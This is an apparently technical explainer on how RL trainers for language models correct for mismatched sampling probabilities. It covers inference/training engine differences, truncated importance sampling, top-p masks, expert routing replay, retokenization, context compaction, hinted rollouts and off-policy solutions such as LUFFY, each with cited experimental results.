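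The sampler was certain to write that token, so the network's probability for it, 0.75, is the wrong number to put in the ratio. The 0.75 would be right for a sampler that drew its tokens at random, which would also have produced other texts.

Noiseless image samplers have a related problem, because they start from random noise but follow a fixed rule from there to the picture. Suppose one step takes a pixel value from 1.00 to 0.90 under the old weights and from 1.00 to 0.91 under the new ones. The recorded path then has probability zero under the new weights, even though the two pictures would look identical. The finished picture does have a probability density, which depends on how the mapping from noise to pictures stretches or squeezes the space around it, but calculating this exactly for large images takes an impractical amount of computation.

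Some reasoning methods remove the randomness from a language model's thinking. COCONUT, for example, feeds the network's hidden states (its internal vectors of numbers) back in as input instead of writing out reasoning tokens. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* that this determinism prevents the exploration that policy gradients need. If the model still samples the words of its final answer, their probability is easy to compute because the hidden reasoning is the same each time. But every rollout in a group then follows the same reasoning and differs only in how it states the conclusion, so comparing their rewards can't show whether different reasoning would have done better.

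Wu and colleagues tested a closely related method, in which the model feeds back a weighted mixture of tokens at each step of its reasoning. For all three models they tried, its average score over eight benchmarks was lower than that of ordinary random sampling. One of them, a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, averaged 72.1 with the mixture, 78.5 with ordinary sampling, and 71.6 when it always took the most probable token. Adding random noise to the mixture raised the score to 79.6 and gave each mixture a probability density that can be used in a ratio.

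## Language-model systems that record the wrong probability

In a left-to-right language model that draws its tokens at random, each answer has a single path, and the model computes each token's probability just before drawing it. The probability that reaches the optimizer can still differ from the one the sampler used. The full correction for one token is its current probability divided by the sampler's, $\pi_\theta/\mu$. This is the product of an *update ratio*, $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, and a *mismatch ratio*, $k=\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu$. PPO and GRPO use only the update ratio, which is enough as long as $k$ is 1. Five common features of language-model systems move $k$ away from 1 or make it meaningless.

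### Two engines for one set of weights

Most systems generate rollouts with an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang and compute gradients with a training engine such as FSDP or Megatron, because the two jobs call for different optimizations. Both engines load the same weights, but their arithmetic differs. Computers round their results, so the order of addition matters. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding 1 + 1 first and then adding the result to 256 gives 258. Engines usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes their errors much smaller. However, a network computes an enormous number of such sums, and an engine may change the order of addition whenever the batch size changes.

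Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*, found tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0. They suspected vLLM and patched it to report the probabilities it sampled from and to compute its last layer in 32-bit precision. These changes narrowed the gap between the two engines' probabilities but didn't close it, as they recount in a later lecture, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (2026). The largest gaps grew with the length of the answer and with the difference in how the two engines split the model across processors.

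The mismatch does harm when, for example, the sampling engine gives a token a probability near 1 and the training engine gives it a probability near 0. The token's mismatch ratio is then close to 0, so it should barely affect the update. An ordinary update gives it full weight, and its gradient is also close to the maximum, because the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability in the training engine.

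The mismatch also causes the baseline to bias the gradient. Subtracting a baseline from the reward normally adds no bias because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples, but it doesn't average to zero over another distribution's samples. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) analyze the leftover term, which they call drift, in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. Drift pulls the trained model toward the inference engine's probabilities after a promising start to an answer and pushes it away from them after a bad start, whichever token comes next.

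Experiments that remove these small errors give the clearest evidence that they matter. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, a generation engine whose token probabilities match FSDP's bit for bit. The first experiments used REINFORCE with one update per batch, without clipping or reusing old samples. When vLLM generated the rollouts for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the score on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score 0.534. When training and generation use engines whose probabilities differ, even fresh samples are off-policy, so making one update per batch doesn't guarantee a ratio of 1.

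### Choosing a denominator

When a system uses separate engines for inference and training, the old probability in GRPO's ratio can be either the one the inference engine recorded or one recomputed in the training engine. Suppose the inference engine drew a token with probability 0.15 and the training engine gives it 0.20 with the same model weights. Recomputing gives an initial ratio of 0.20/0.20 = 1, which ignores the mismatch. Using the recorded probability gives 0.20/0.15 ≈ 1.33, which is the correct importance weight. But with a clip width of 0.2, this ratio is already above the upper limit of 1.2, so clipping removes the token's gradient from the start if its advantage is positive.

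Both choices failed in the VeXact experiments with GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With VeXact rollouts, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. With vLLM's recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. VeXact also did better in runs with other random seeds, another dataset and a Llama model.

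It is less certain why the recorded probabilities fail. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* attributes the failure to the optimizer improving the training engine's version of the policy in ways that don't always carry over to the inference engine. In the first ten steps of one run, 17.3% of token log-probabilities moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none under VeXact. The zero is surprising because tokens share weights, so an update on one can push others the wrong way even in exact arithmetic. Premature clipping may also contribute.

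### Capping the mismatch ratio

The remedy that Yao and colleagues proposed keeps the correction apart from the clipping. *Truncated importance sampling* multiplies PPO's clipped expression by the mismatch ratio, up to a cap $C$:

$$\min(k_t,\,C)\cdot L(\rho_t,A_t).$$

The training engine supplies both probabilities in the update ratio $\rho_t$, so clipping depends only on how far the policy has moved. The mismatch ratio acts only as a weight. In the example, $\rho_t$ starts at 1 and the token is weighted by 1.33. This is legitimate because, as Hilton points out, the correction and the clip can use different denominators.

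The correction caps the ratio because rare, very large ratios ruin the estimate. When Yao and colleagues tested a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the capped correction worked consistently, while recomputing the probabilities, using a single combined ratio, and leaving the ratio uncapped each failed at least some of the time. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose engines disagreed less, the correction didn't always help, but it did no harm.

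Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, looked at where the large ratios come from. They wrote the mismatch ratio as

$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon},$$

where $p$ is the training engine's probability for the token and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two engines' log-odds. Measured this way, the disagreement is about equally large for likely and unlikely tokens. Its effect on $k$ is not. If $e^\varepsilon=2$, a token with $p=0.1$ has a ratio of 1.9, and one with $p=0.99$ has a ratio of 1.01. A fixed cap of 2 therefore catches the unlikely token once $e^\varepsilon$ passes 2.1, but the likely one only when it passes 101. Their own method, calibrated importance sampling, uses the cap $1+\lambda(1-p)$ with $\lambda=2.3$, which is about 3.1 for the unlikely token and 1.02 for the likely one.

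They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with three random seeds per method. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Treatment of the mismatch ratio | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Used without a cap | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
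| Fixed cap | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Tokens outside a fixed band dropped | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Cap that depends on the token's probability | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The calibrated cap beats the next-best method by less than a point on every model, and results vary about as much between seeds, so the ranking at the top is uncertain. None of the uncorrected runs collapsed, perhaps because GSM8K is easy. Yao and colleagues also saw little effect on simple tasks, but instability on hard ones.

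A more informative ablation, on the smallest model, kept the calibrated cap but also raised very small weights to at least $(1+p)/2$. This reduced the average score from 34.8 to 6.0, far below the 28.9 the model scored before any training. A small weight means that the inference engine gave the token a much higher probability than the training engine did. Keeping these weights small therefore matters, even though weights below 1 can't make the variance blow up.

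### Discarding whole answers

A cap on each token doesn't limit the total mismatch across an answer, which can be large even when each token's mismatch is modest. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, examined four GRPO runs in which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to use tools. In all four, including those with a single update per batch, gradients suddenly exploded and the model collapsed. One remedy they developed is *sequence masking*, which excludes an answer from the update if its overall mismatch is too large.

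*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report on the model of that name, describes a one-sided form. It removes an answer if the advantage is negative and

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\frac{\mu(y_t\mid\cdot)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid\cdot)}>\delta,$$

that is, if the sampler's probabilities exceed the current policy's by too much on average. Since $\mu$ comes straight from the inference engine, the test covers both engine mismatch and policy updates. DeepSeek's reasoning is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and a bad answer that it would no longer write can mislead it. Good answers stay in the batch however unlikely they have become.

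In the VeXact experiments, rejecting answers by their mismatch ratio worked better than rejecting them by the full ratio $\pi_\theta/\mu$. Combining a token cap with rejection by mismatch ratio came closest to the run without mismatch. Correcting for the mismatch afterwards can therefore recover most of the benefit of exact arithmetic, at least on mathematics problems with a model of this size. However, this method discards some data and needs two thresholds that are hard to choose without a mismatch-free run for comparison.

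### Old weights behave differently from rounding

Some systems let the inference engine keep generating samples with old weights while training continues. This reduces waiting but adds a policy lag to the numerical gap. Li and colleagues separated the two with small Qwen3 models on the arithmetic game Countdown. Over 40 steps, the numerical gap stayed roughly constant, while the lag compounded because a biased update moved the policy further from the sampler, which made the next update more biased.

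A 600-million-parameter model reached 46.5% accuracy with matched engines and current weights. When the sampler stored its weights in 8-bit precision, the model reached 26.4% without correction and 43.2% with a capped ratio. When the sampler instead kept its initial weights for all 40 steps, accuracy ended at 0.2% without correction and 20.9% with the capped ratio. The proposed remedy for lag is to track the effective number of samples and send new weights to the sampler once it falls below half the actual number. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it fell below half at step 11, the same step at which importance sampling began to go wrong.

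A simpler scheme has worked at the largest scale. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a trillion-parameter model with a single ratio, the training engine's current probability divided by the inference engine's recorded one. The same combined ratio failed in the smaller GRPO runs, but *Ring-Zero* uses it only as a weight with an upper cap. The weight never switches off a token's gradient, so a mismatch between the engines can't trigger clipping. They found that the gap between the engines' probabilities grew as answers became longer during training. Between two stages of reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the original model on shortened correct answers, which greatly reduced the gap.

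### Making the engines identical

If both engines perform the same operations in the same order, every mismatch ratio is exactly 1 and no cap is needed. Engineers at vLLM and TorchTitan, a training engine, achieved this for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by checking every operation in the forward pass and writing matching backward passes, as vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes. Over 100 steps on GSM8K, the run with identical arithmetic learned faster and reached a higher reward than the one with ordinary arithmetic.

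It was also 2.4 times slower, because fast engines use different operations for different batch sizes, which exact agreement rules out. The slowdown matters because generation already takes most of the training time. It took about 70% in the 32-billion-parameter setup that Yao and colleagues studied, and they used truncated importance sampling to allow faster rollouts at lower precision. Identical engines are therefore most useful as a reference for testing faster corrections. They also fix only rounding differences, and a sampler can record the wrong probability for other reasons.

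### Tokens that the sampler could not draw

Many samplers remove unlikely tokens before drawing one. *Top-k* sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, while *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If the trainer uses the full vocabulary, it computes probabilities for a different distribution from the one the sampler used.

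Suppose the model gives four tokens the probabilities below and the sampler uses top-p with $p=0.9$. The probabilities of A, B and C add up to 0.95, so the sampler removes D and divides the other three probabilities by 0.95. An update then changes the model's probabilities.

| Token | Model before update | Sampler | Model after update | After update, without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.526 | 0.45 | 0.529 |
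| B | 0.30 | 0.316 | 0.25 | 0.294 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.158 | 0.15 | 0.176 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

Suppose the rollout contains B with a negative advantage, and the clip width is 0.2. Dividing the model's new probability by the sampler's gives 0.25/0.316 ≈ 0.79, which is below 0.8, so clipping removes B's gradient. But most of that drop comes from the rescaling and from the change in D, which the sampler could not have drawn. Among the three available tokens, B fell only from 0.316 to 0.294, a ratio of 0.93, so it should keep its gradient.

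DeepSeek's solution for V3.2, Keep Sampling Mask, stores the set of allowed tokens at each position and applies it again in training. Both probabilities are then computed over the same tokens, as in the table's last column. The stored set also changes the gradient, so that the update at this position leaves D's score unchanged. Otherwise, raising the probability of B would lower the scores of all other tokens, including D.

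*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that top-p sampling with the stored sets kept the model's language consistent during reinforcement learning, but it gives no figures. A drawback in principle is that a stored set can become outdated. After the update, A, B and C have a total probability of only 0.85, so applying top-p again would include D. The stored set still excludes D, so the calculation misses its rise from 0.05 to 0.15, and no rollout in the batch could show whether D is any good. The numerator is therefore the probability under a restricted version of the new policy, which is a reasonable approximation while the allowed sets change slowly.

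A trainer that does not store the sets of tokens kept by truncation can avoid the problem by sampling from the whole vocabulary, as Li and colleagues did in their experiments. But the sampler then sometimes draws extremely unlikely tokens, which DeepSeek uses truncation to keep out of the training data.

### Experts that change when the model rescores a token

In each mixture-of-experts layer of a model, a small router scores the layer's subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one receives the token. The token then passes through different parameters, so the small difference becomes a large one and carries into later layers.

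Yu and colleagues recorded which experts each engine selected in a 24-layer Qwen1.5 mixture-of-experts model, which uses four experts per token in each layer. On average, the selected sets differed in 3.69 layers per position, and they matched in every layer at only 8% of positions. Among the top candidate tokens, 9.87% had log-probabilities that differed between the engines by more than 0.5, a factor of about 1.65 in probability. In an ordinary model, which sends every token through all its parameters, the share was 0.003%.

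Routing explains part of that contrast. The log-probabilities differed by more than 0.5 at 4.5% of positions where the engines agreed on routing in all layers, and at 18.5% of positions where they disagreed in seven or more. Earlier tokens may account for some of the remaining difference, because the engines had disagreed on routing somewhere in the text before almost every position. In the same study, training in a 16-bit format with finer rounding than bfloat16 improved average accuracy by less than 0.3 points over no correction on all three models.

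*Routing replay* deals with the cause directly. The inference engine saves which experts it used for each token, and the training engine uses those experts instead of computing its own routing. For the Qwen1.5 model, this means storing 96 small numbers per token. At one byte per number, a 10,000-token answer needs about a megabyte. DeepSeek calls its version Keep Routing, has used it since a model released in March 2025, and describes it as crucial for stable training.

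Replay also keeps the experts fixed while the policy changes, which was its role in the GRPO baseline of Zheng and colleagues. But the new weights might select different experts, which the next rollouts will use. The replayed probability is then not quite the new policy's own, much as scoring a diffusion model's text along its old filling order can miss a change of order. Replay therefore removes the mismatch exactly at the old weights, but only approximately as training continues.

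### Text that comes back as different tokens

A left-to-right model can generate a given sequence of tokens in only one way, but it can often generate a given text in several, because different tokens can spell the same string. A model might write "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING". If the system stores only the text and converts it back later, the tokenizer may produce "HAV" and "ING". The trainer then computes probabilities for two tokens that the model never sampled. The recorded probabilities of "H" and "AVING" can't serve as the denominators in their probability ratios, and if the new version has a different number of tokens, the two lists of probabilities can't be matched token by token.

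Agents often run into this problem because the system has to convert the model's output to text to check for tool calls. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* lists two other causes. First, software may parse a tool call into a data object and then write it out again with different spacing. It may even correct a formatting error, in which case training never penalizes the mistake. Second, the generation and training programs may use different chat templates, the rules that turn a list of messages into one string. Token-level importance sampling can't fix these problems, because it only reweights the tokens in the batch, and those aren't the tokens the model generated.

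The fix is to keep the original token numbers. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) states that tokens should never be re-encoded after decoding. The system adds each sampled token to a running list and uses the decoded text only to decide which tool to run. It converts the tool's reply to tokens once, appends them, and marks them as text the model didn't write, so they don't contribute to the gradient. vLLM can return token numbers along with the text, so agents built on text-only interfaces can follow the same rule.

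The remaining condition is that adding a tool's reply must not change how the template writes the earlier messages. Hugging Face tested 19 model families, and all but Qwen3 met it. Qwen3's template inserted an empty thinking block only in the last assistant message. Once a tool's reply followed, the template no longer treated that message as the last, so the block disappeared. A one-line change to the template fixed this.

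Neither vLLM nor Hugging Face measures how often tokens change in practice or how much this hurts performance. The mechanism alone is reason enough to pass tokens through unchanged, because doing so takes almost no extra work and makes the recorded path exact.

### Agents that rewrite their own context

Long tasks can fill a model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. Many agents handle this with *compaction*, in which the model writes a summary, the system deletes most of the earlier conversation, and the model continues from the summary. All later tokens depend on the summary, not on the deleted text. A trainer that joins the whole episode into one transcript would therefore compute the wrong probabilities for those tokens, even if the engines were identical and the token numbers were right.

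For example, suppose an agent finds the file it needs, but its summary leaves out the file's name, so it searches again. Given the summary, the search command has probability 0.6. Given the full transcript, which includes the name, the same command might have probability 0.03. The mismatch ratio would be 0.05 before any update, although nothing went wrong in the sampling.

Hugging Face concludes that the objective is undefined once an agent rewrites its history. It recommends training only on the tokens after the last rewrite, which can leave a few hundred tokens out of tens of thousands. The conclusion is too strong. Every token the model wrote, including those in the summaries, has a definite probability given the context $c_t$ that was visible at the time. The log-probability of the model's choices over the whole episode is

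$$\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t).$$

To compute the log-probability of a recorded path, the trainer only has to split the episode wherever the context changed and score each segment in the context that the model saw. The gradient of this log-probability is a valid policy gradient. If a system changes the prompt between sampling and training, the trainer likewise has to score the samples under the prompt used for sampling.

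*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) follows this rule for a web-search agent. It computes the old and current probabilities in the recorded context and never reruns the compaction during training, because a new summary would put the old tokens in a context they were not sampled in.

Splitting an episode into segments can change how much each token and each episode counts in the loss. If the trainer averages the loss within each segment and then adds the averages, each token in a 500-token summary counts 20 times as much as a token in a 10,000-token segment of work. An episode with three compactions would have seven segments, four of work and three summaries, so it would count seven times as much as an episode with none.

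*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by averaging over all the model's tokens in the batch, so that every token counts equally. It trains with PPO and a second network that estimates future reward. Calculating advantages separately for each segment would place the final reward at the end of every segment, as if early work had led to success immediately. To account for the distance to the end of the task, the method multiplies the advantages in segment $s$ by $(\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}$, where $N_{>s}$ is the number of trained tokens in later segments and $\gamma\lambda$ is PPO's usual discount per token. If $\gamma\lambda$ were 0.9999, a segment with 10,000 trained tokens after it would keep 37% of its advantage.

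They tested both choices on GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, using 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The model solved 59.8% of the tasks before this training and 66.4% after it. Averaging by segment instead of by token reduced the result to 60.0%, and leaving out the distance adjustment reduced it to 63.0%. The reported spread of 0.7 to 1.9 points comes from repeated evaluations, so it doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. The developers of GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters, used the method in its training.

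*AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lets the model decide when to compact. It also splits the episode at each rewrite and averages over all tokens, but it uses a simpler weighting in which every segment receives the episode's group advantage from GRPO, with no discount for distance. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 30.4% of SWE-bench Verified at the start, 32.2% after fine-tuning on corrected examples of compaction, and 39.6% after reinforcement learning. Because the reinforcement learning trained coding and compaction together, the gain doesn't show how much the weighting contributed.

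*Glasseek* weights each segment by its share of the episode's tokens, which again makes all tokens in an episode count equally, but it leaves the summaries out of the update. Because the policy writes the summaries, the gradient omits some of the choices that led to the reward. Leaving them out would be correct if a separate, fixed program wrote them. When Li and colleagues left the summaries out of CompactionRL's update, the score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.4% to 64.5%, and the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 26.2% to 21.7%. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the Terminal-Bench score fell from 20.2% to 12.4%.

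## Training on hinted, rewritten or borrowed text

When an agent compacts its context, the trainer can still score every token in the context it was sampled in. Other methods deliberately sample an answer with extra help in the prompt, or take one from another model or a person, and then train the policy to write that answer from the question alone.

Trainers usually turn to hinted, rewritten or borrowed text because the model rarely succeeds on its own. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight answers contain no correct one. GRPO learns nothing from these groups because every answer gets the same reward. Hints, rewrites and borrowed text provide successes, but these come from a sampler that differs from the policy, and the trainer can correct for the difference only if it knows the sampler's probabilities.

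### Sampling with a hint, training without it

A hint is the easiest case, because the same model writes the answer and both probabilities are available. Write $x$ for the bare question and $g(x)$ for the question with a hint, such as the opening lines of a reference solution. The model chose each token after reading $g(x)$, but the aim is to improve its answers to $x$. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, therefore use the ratio

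$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid g(x),y_{<t})}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid g(x),y_{<t})}.$$

The first factor is the ordinary update ratio. The second is a mismatch ratio, caused by the hint instead of by rounding.

Suppose the model solves a problem with probability $p=0.01$ from the bare question and $q=0.5$ with the hint. For whole answers, the correction ratio averages $p/q=0.02$ among correct hinted answers and $(1-p)/(1-q)=1.98$ among wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as sensible credit assignment, because a success that depended on the hint gets little credit and a failure despite the hint gets a larger penalty.

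An unbiased correction has the same average gradient as sampling from the bare question, and that gradient is small for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time. The hint only spreads the positive signal across more rollouts, so that half of them carry a small positive weight instead of one in a hundred carrying a full one. The larger penalties on failures add little to the average gradient. Almost all of the bare policy's answers are wrong, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over all its answers, so the gradients from the wrong ones nearly cancel.

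Agrawal and colleagues prove that the update is unbiased for whole-answer ratios without clipping, but their experiments use clipped ratios for single tokens, so the algorithm they ran is not the unbiased one. If an answer of 200 tokens has a whole-answer ratio of 0.02 and the hint's influence is spread evenly, each token's ratio is $0.02^{1/200}\approx0.98$. A successful answer then keeps about 98% of its credit, instead of the 2% it would keep under the whole-answer ratio. If the hint mattered at only one token, that token would get weight 0.02 and the others would get full weight, so the update would barely reinforce the step the policy was missing.

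Clipping adds another distortion, because the hint can push a token's ratio outside the clipping band before any update. If the hint made a token in a wrong answer more than 1.25 times as likely, that token gets no gradient from the start. Truncated importance sampling avoids the equivalent problem with mismatched engines by keeping the mismatch ratio out of the clip, and the same separation would work here.

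Agrawal and colleagues also bound the variance of the hint's correction for a single token. If each of the hint's $n$ tokens shifts that token's log-probability by at most $\eta$, the variance is at most $e^{2n\eta}-1$. For a 200-token hint with $\eta=0.01$, the bound is about 54, which is a weak guarantee. But the bound grows with the hint's length, which supports their advice to use the shortest hint that produces a success.

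How the system chooses the hint also matters, because that choice is part of the sampling process. One variant of Off-Context GRPO lengthens the hint during training until a group contains a correct answer, then trains on that group. Suppose each group has 16 answers and the hinted model gets 5% of its answers right. At least one answer is correct in 56% of groups, so correct answers make up 0.05/0.56 ≈ 9% of the answers in the groups that the system keeps. The model's recorded probabilities for correct answers are then too low by a factor of 1.8. The recommended variant avoids this bias and takes less compute, because it chooses the hint length before training and then samples new answers.

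### Keeping the hint in both terms

A simpler choice is to leave the hint in the prompt during the update, for both the numerator and the denominator of the probability ratio. The ratio then starts at 1 and GRPO works as usual. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) defend this choice in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*. In their method, SAGE, the model condenses a reference solution into a short plan and uses it as a hint, but only on problems where every sample in the group has failed.

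The best hint for GRPO makes the model succeed about half the time. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers contains both successes and failures with probability $1-(1-p)^G-p^G$, which is largest at $p=0.5$. For eight answers, this probability is 99% at $p=0.5$ and 8% at $p=0.01$. A hint that gives away the solution is as useless as no hint, because every answer is then correct. SAGE therefore keeps rewriting its hints as the model improves.

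Liao and colleagues object to removing the hint from the update because the training data would no longer match the policy and learning would become less stable. The objection is fair when the ratio is not corrected, and Agrawal and colleagues show such a run, in which the gradients spiked and the reward collapsed. It does not apply to the corrected ratio, which accounts for the mismatch by using the sample's probability given the hint as the denominator.

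Keeping the hint changes GRPO's objective to success on hinted questions, although users will ask questions without hints. Agrawal and colleagues give a toy example with two ways of solving a problem. A shortcut always works with the hint and never without it, while a robust method works with the same fixed probability either way. Training with the hint in both terms favors the shortcut. Methods that keep the hint rely on hinted and unhinted prompts being similar enough for skills to carry over.

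They often carry over. Liao and colleagues tested SAGE on six benchmarks, where it beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 1.2 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 1.3 with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the two approaches. They collected 595 competition problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had failed 64 times each, and repeated the selection for two smaller models. They also reimplemented POPE, BREAD and PrefixRL, three earlier methods that keep the hint. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on three other sets of mathematics problems.

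| Method | Place of the hint | 7B model | 3B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No hint | 27.8 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| POPE | Both terms | 30.3 | 24.0 | 17.9 |
| BREAD | Both terms | 29.5 | 22.7 | 17.5 |
| PrefixRL | Both terms, as the start of the answer | 28.4 | 23.4 | 16.4 |
| Off-Context GRPO | Denominator only | 31.7 | 25.2 | 19.4 |

The corrected ratio does best at every model size, but it beats POPE by only 1.2 to 1.5 points. At 7B, most of that margin comes from one benchmark on which results varied by about 2 points between seeds, and the smaller models had a single seed each. When the 7B model had 16 attempts per problem, POPE and Off-Context GRPO tied at 51.4%. On small models, BREAD and PrefixRL fall below plain GRPO but POPE does not, although Agrawal and colleagues write that methods that keep the hint do. The 3B model solved 6.1% of the hard training problems after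 POPE and 1.3% after Off-Context GRPO.

*Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also uses the corrected ratio, in training an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images with the help of code. When all eight of the model's answers to a question were wrong, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a hint that left out the answer. Adding hinted rollouts raised average accuracy over 13 benchmarks from 57.8% to 59.0%. Wang and colleagues didn't test the hints with a different ratio, so this gain doesn't show whether the correction helped.

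### Mixing samplers with known probabilities

Systems that use hints usually also sample some answers without them. If a fraction $\alpha$ of rollouts comes from the hinted prompt, the probability of an answer under the whole procedure is

$$\mu(y\mid x)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)+\alpha\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid g(x)).$$

Dividing by this mixture and dividing by each rollout's probability under its own prompt both give unbiased estimates, but the mixture's are much less noisy. Suppose half the rollouts are hinted, and an answer has probability 0.1 without the hint and 0.001 with it. If a hinted rollout contains this answer, dividing by its probability under the hinted prompt gives it a weight of 0.1/0.001 = 100, while dividing by the mixture gives it 0.1/0.0505 ≈ 1.98. Before the policy is updated, no answer can get a mixture weight above 2, because the denominator is always at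 least half the probability without the hint. The mixture requires an extra scoring pass for each rollout, under the prompt that did not produce it.

REX-RAG, a 2025 method for models that search documents while reasoning, corrects for a similar mixture. It adds exploratory prompts to help the model out of dead ends, then uses importance sampling to account for the changed distribution.

The mixture can also include a second model, if that model's probabilities are available and it splits text into the same tokens. But a correct denominator doesn't make the second model's answers useful. If the policy gives each token of a 1,000-token answer 0.9 times the probability that the second model gave it, the ratio for the whole answer is about $10^{-46}$. The exact correction estimates how the policy performs on its own answers, and the policy would almost never write this one. Learning from a much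 better model therefore requires a bias toward that model's text, even when every probability is known.

### Setting the denominator to 1

Text written by people has no sampling probability, and many commercial models don't return the probabilities of their samples. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, which sets the missing probability in the ratio's denominator to 1. For each problem, LUFFY groups seven answers from the policy with one stored solution from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The stored solution's advantage is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 when the policy's answers are all wrong and 0 when they are all correct, so the policy imitates stored solutions less as it improves.

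With a denominator of 1, the ratio for a borrowed token is simply $w=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, and the gradient of its log-probability gets that weight. This favors the wrong tokens. One that the policy already expects, with probability 0.9, counts 90 times as much as an unfamiliar one with probability 0.01. Yan and colleagues saw the policy reinforce what it already knew and stop exploring. They therefore replace $w$ in the objective with

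$$f(w)=\frac{w}{w+0.1},\qquad\text{which gives the gradient weight}\qquad w\,f'(w)=\frac{0.1\,w}{(w+0.1)^2}.$$

| Token's probability under the policy | Weight with denominator 1 | Weight after reshaping | Weight in supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1 |

Reshaping shifts weight toward tokens that are unlikely but possible under the policy, with the most weight at probability 0.1. Tokens that are almost impossible under the policy still get almost no weight, whereas supervised training weights all tokens equally.

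The result is no longer an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient. Importance sampling requires a sampler that has a chance of producing everything the policy might write. A file with one stored solution per problem doesn't meet this requirement, even if we assign that solution a probability of 1 because the file always supplies it.

LUFFY also loses the limit on step size. It omits the clip for borrowed text, but the clip would have had no effect there. The stored solutions are all correct, so their advantages are never negative, and the ratio can't exceed 1, so it never reaches the upper limit of 1.2. The only remaining limit is that a token's weight shrinks as its probability approaches 1. Yan and colleagues state that their convergence guarantee still holds with the shortcut, but their proof assumes unbiased gradients and a positive lower bound on the weights, and a weight equal to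 the policy's own probability can be arbitrarily close to 0.

The reported results are still good. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model averaged 50.1% with LUFFY, 48.2% with supervised training on the same solutions followed by reinforcement learning, 45.5% with reinforcement learning on its own answers alone, and 44.1% with supervised training alone. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, LUFFY led ordinary reinforcement learning by only half a point, 57.8% to 57.3%, while supervised training scored 47.5%. When the borrowed solutions were used without the reshaping, accuracy rose quickly at first but then leveled off near that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

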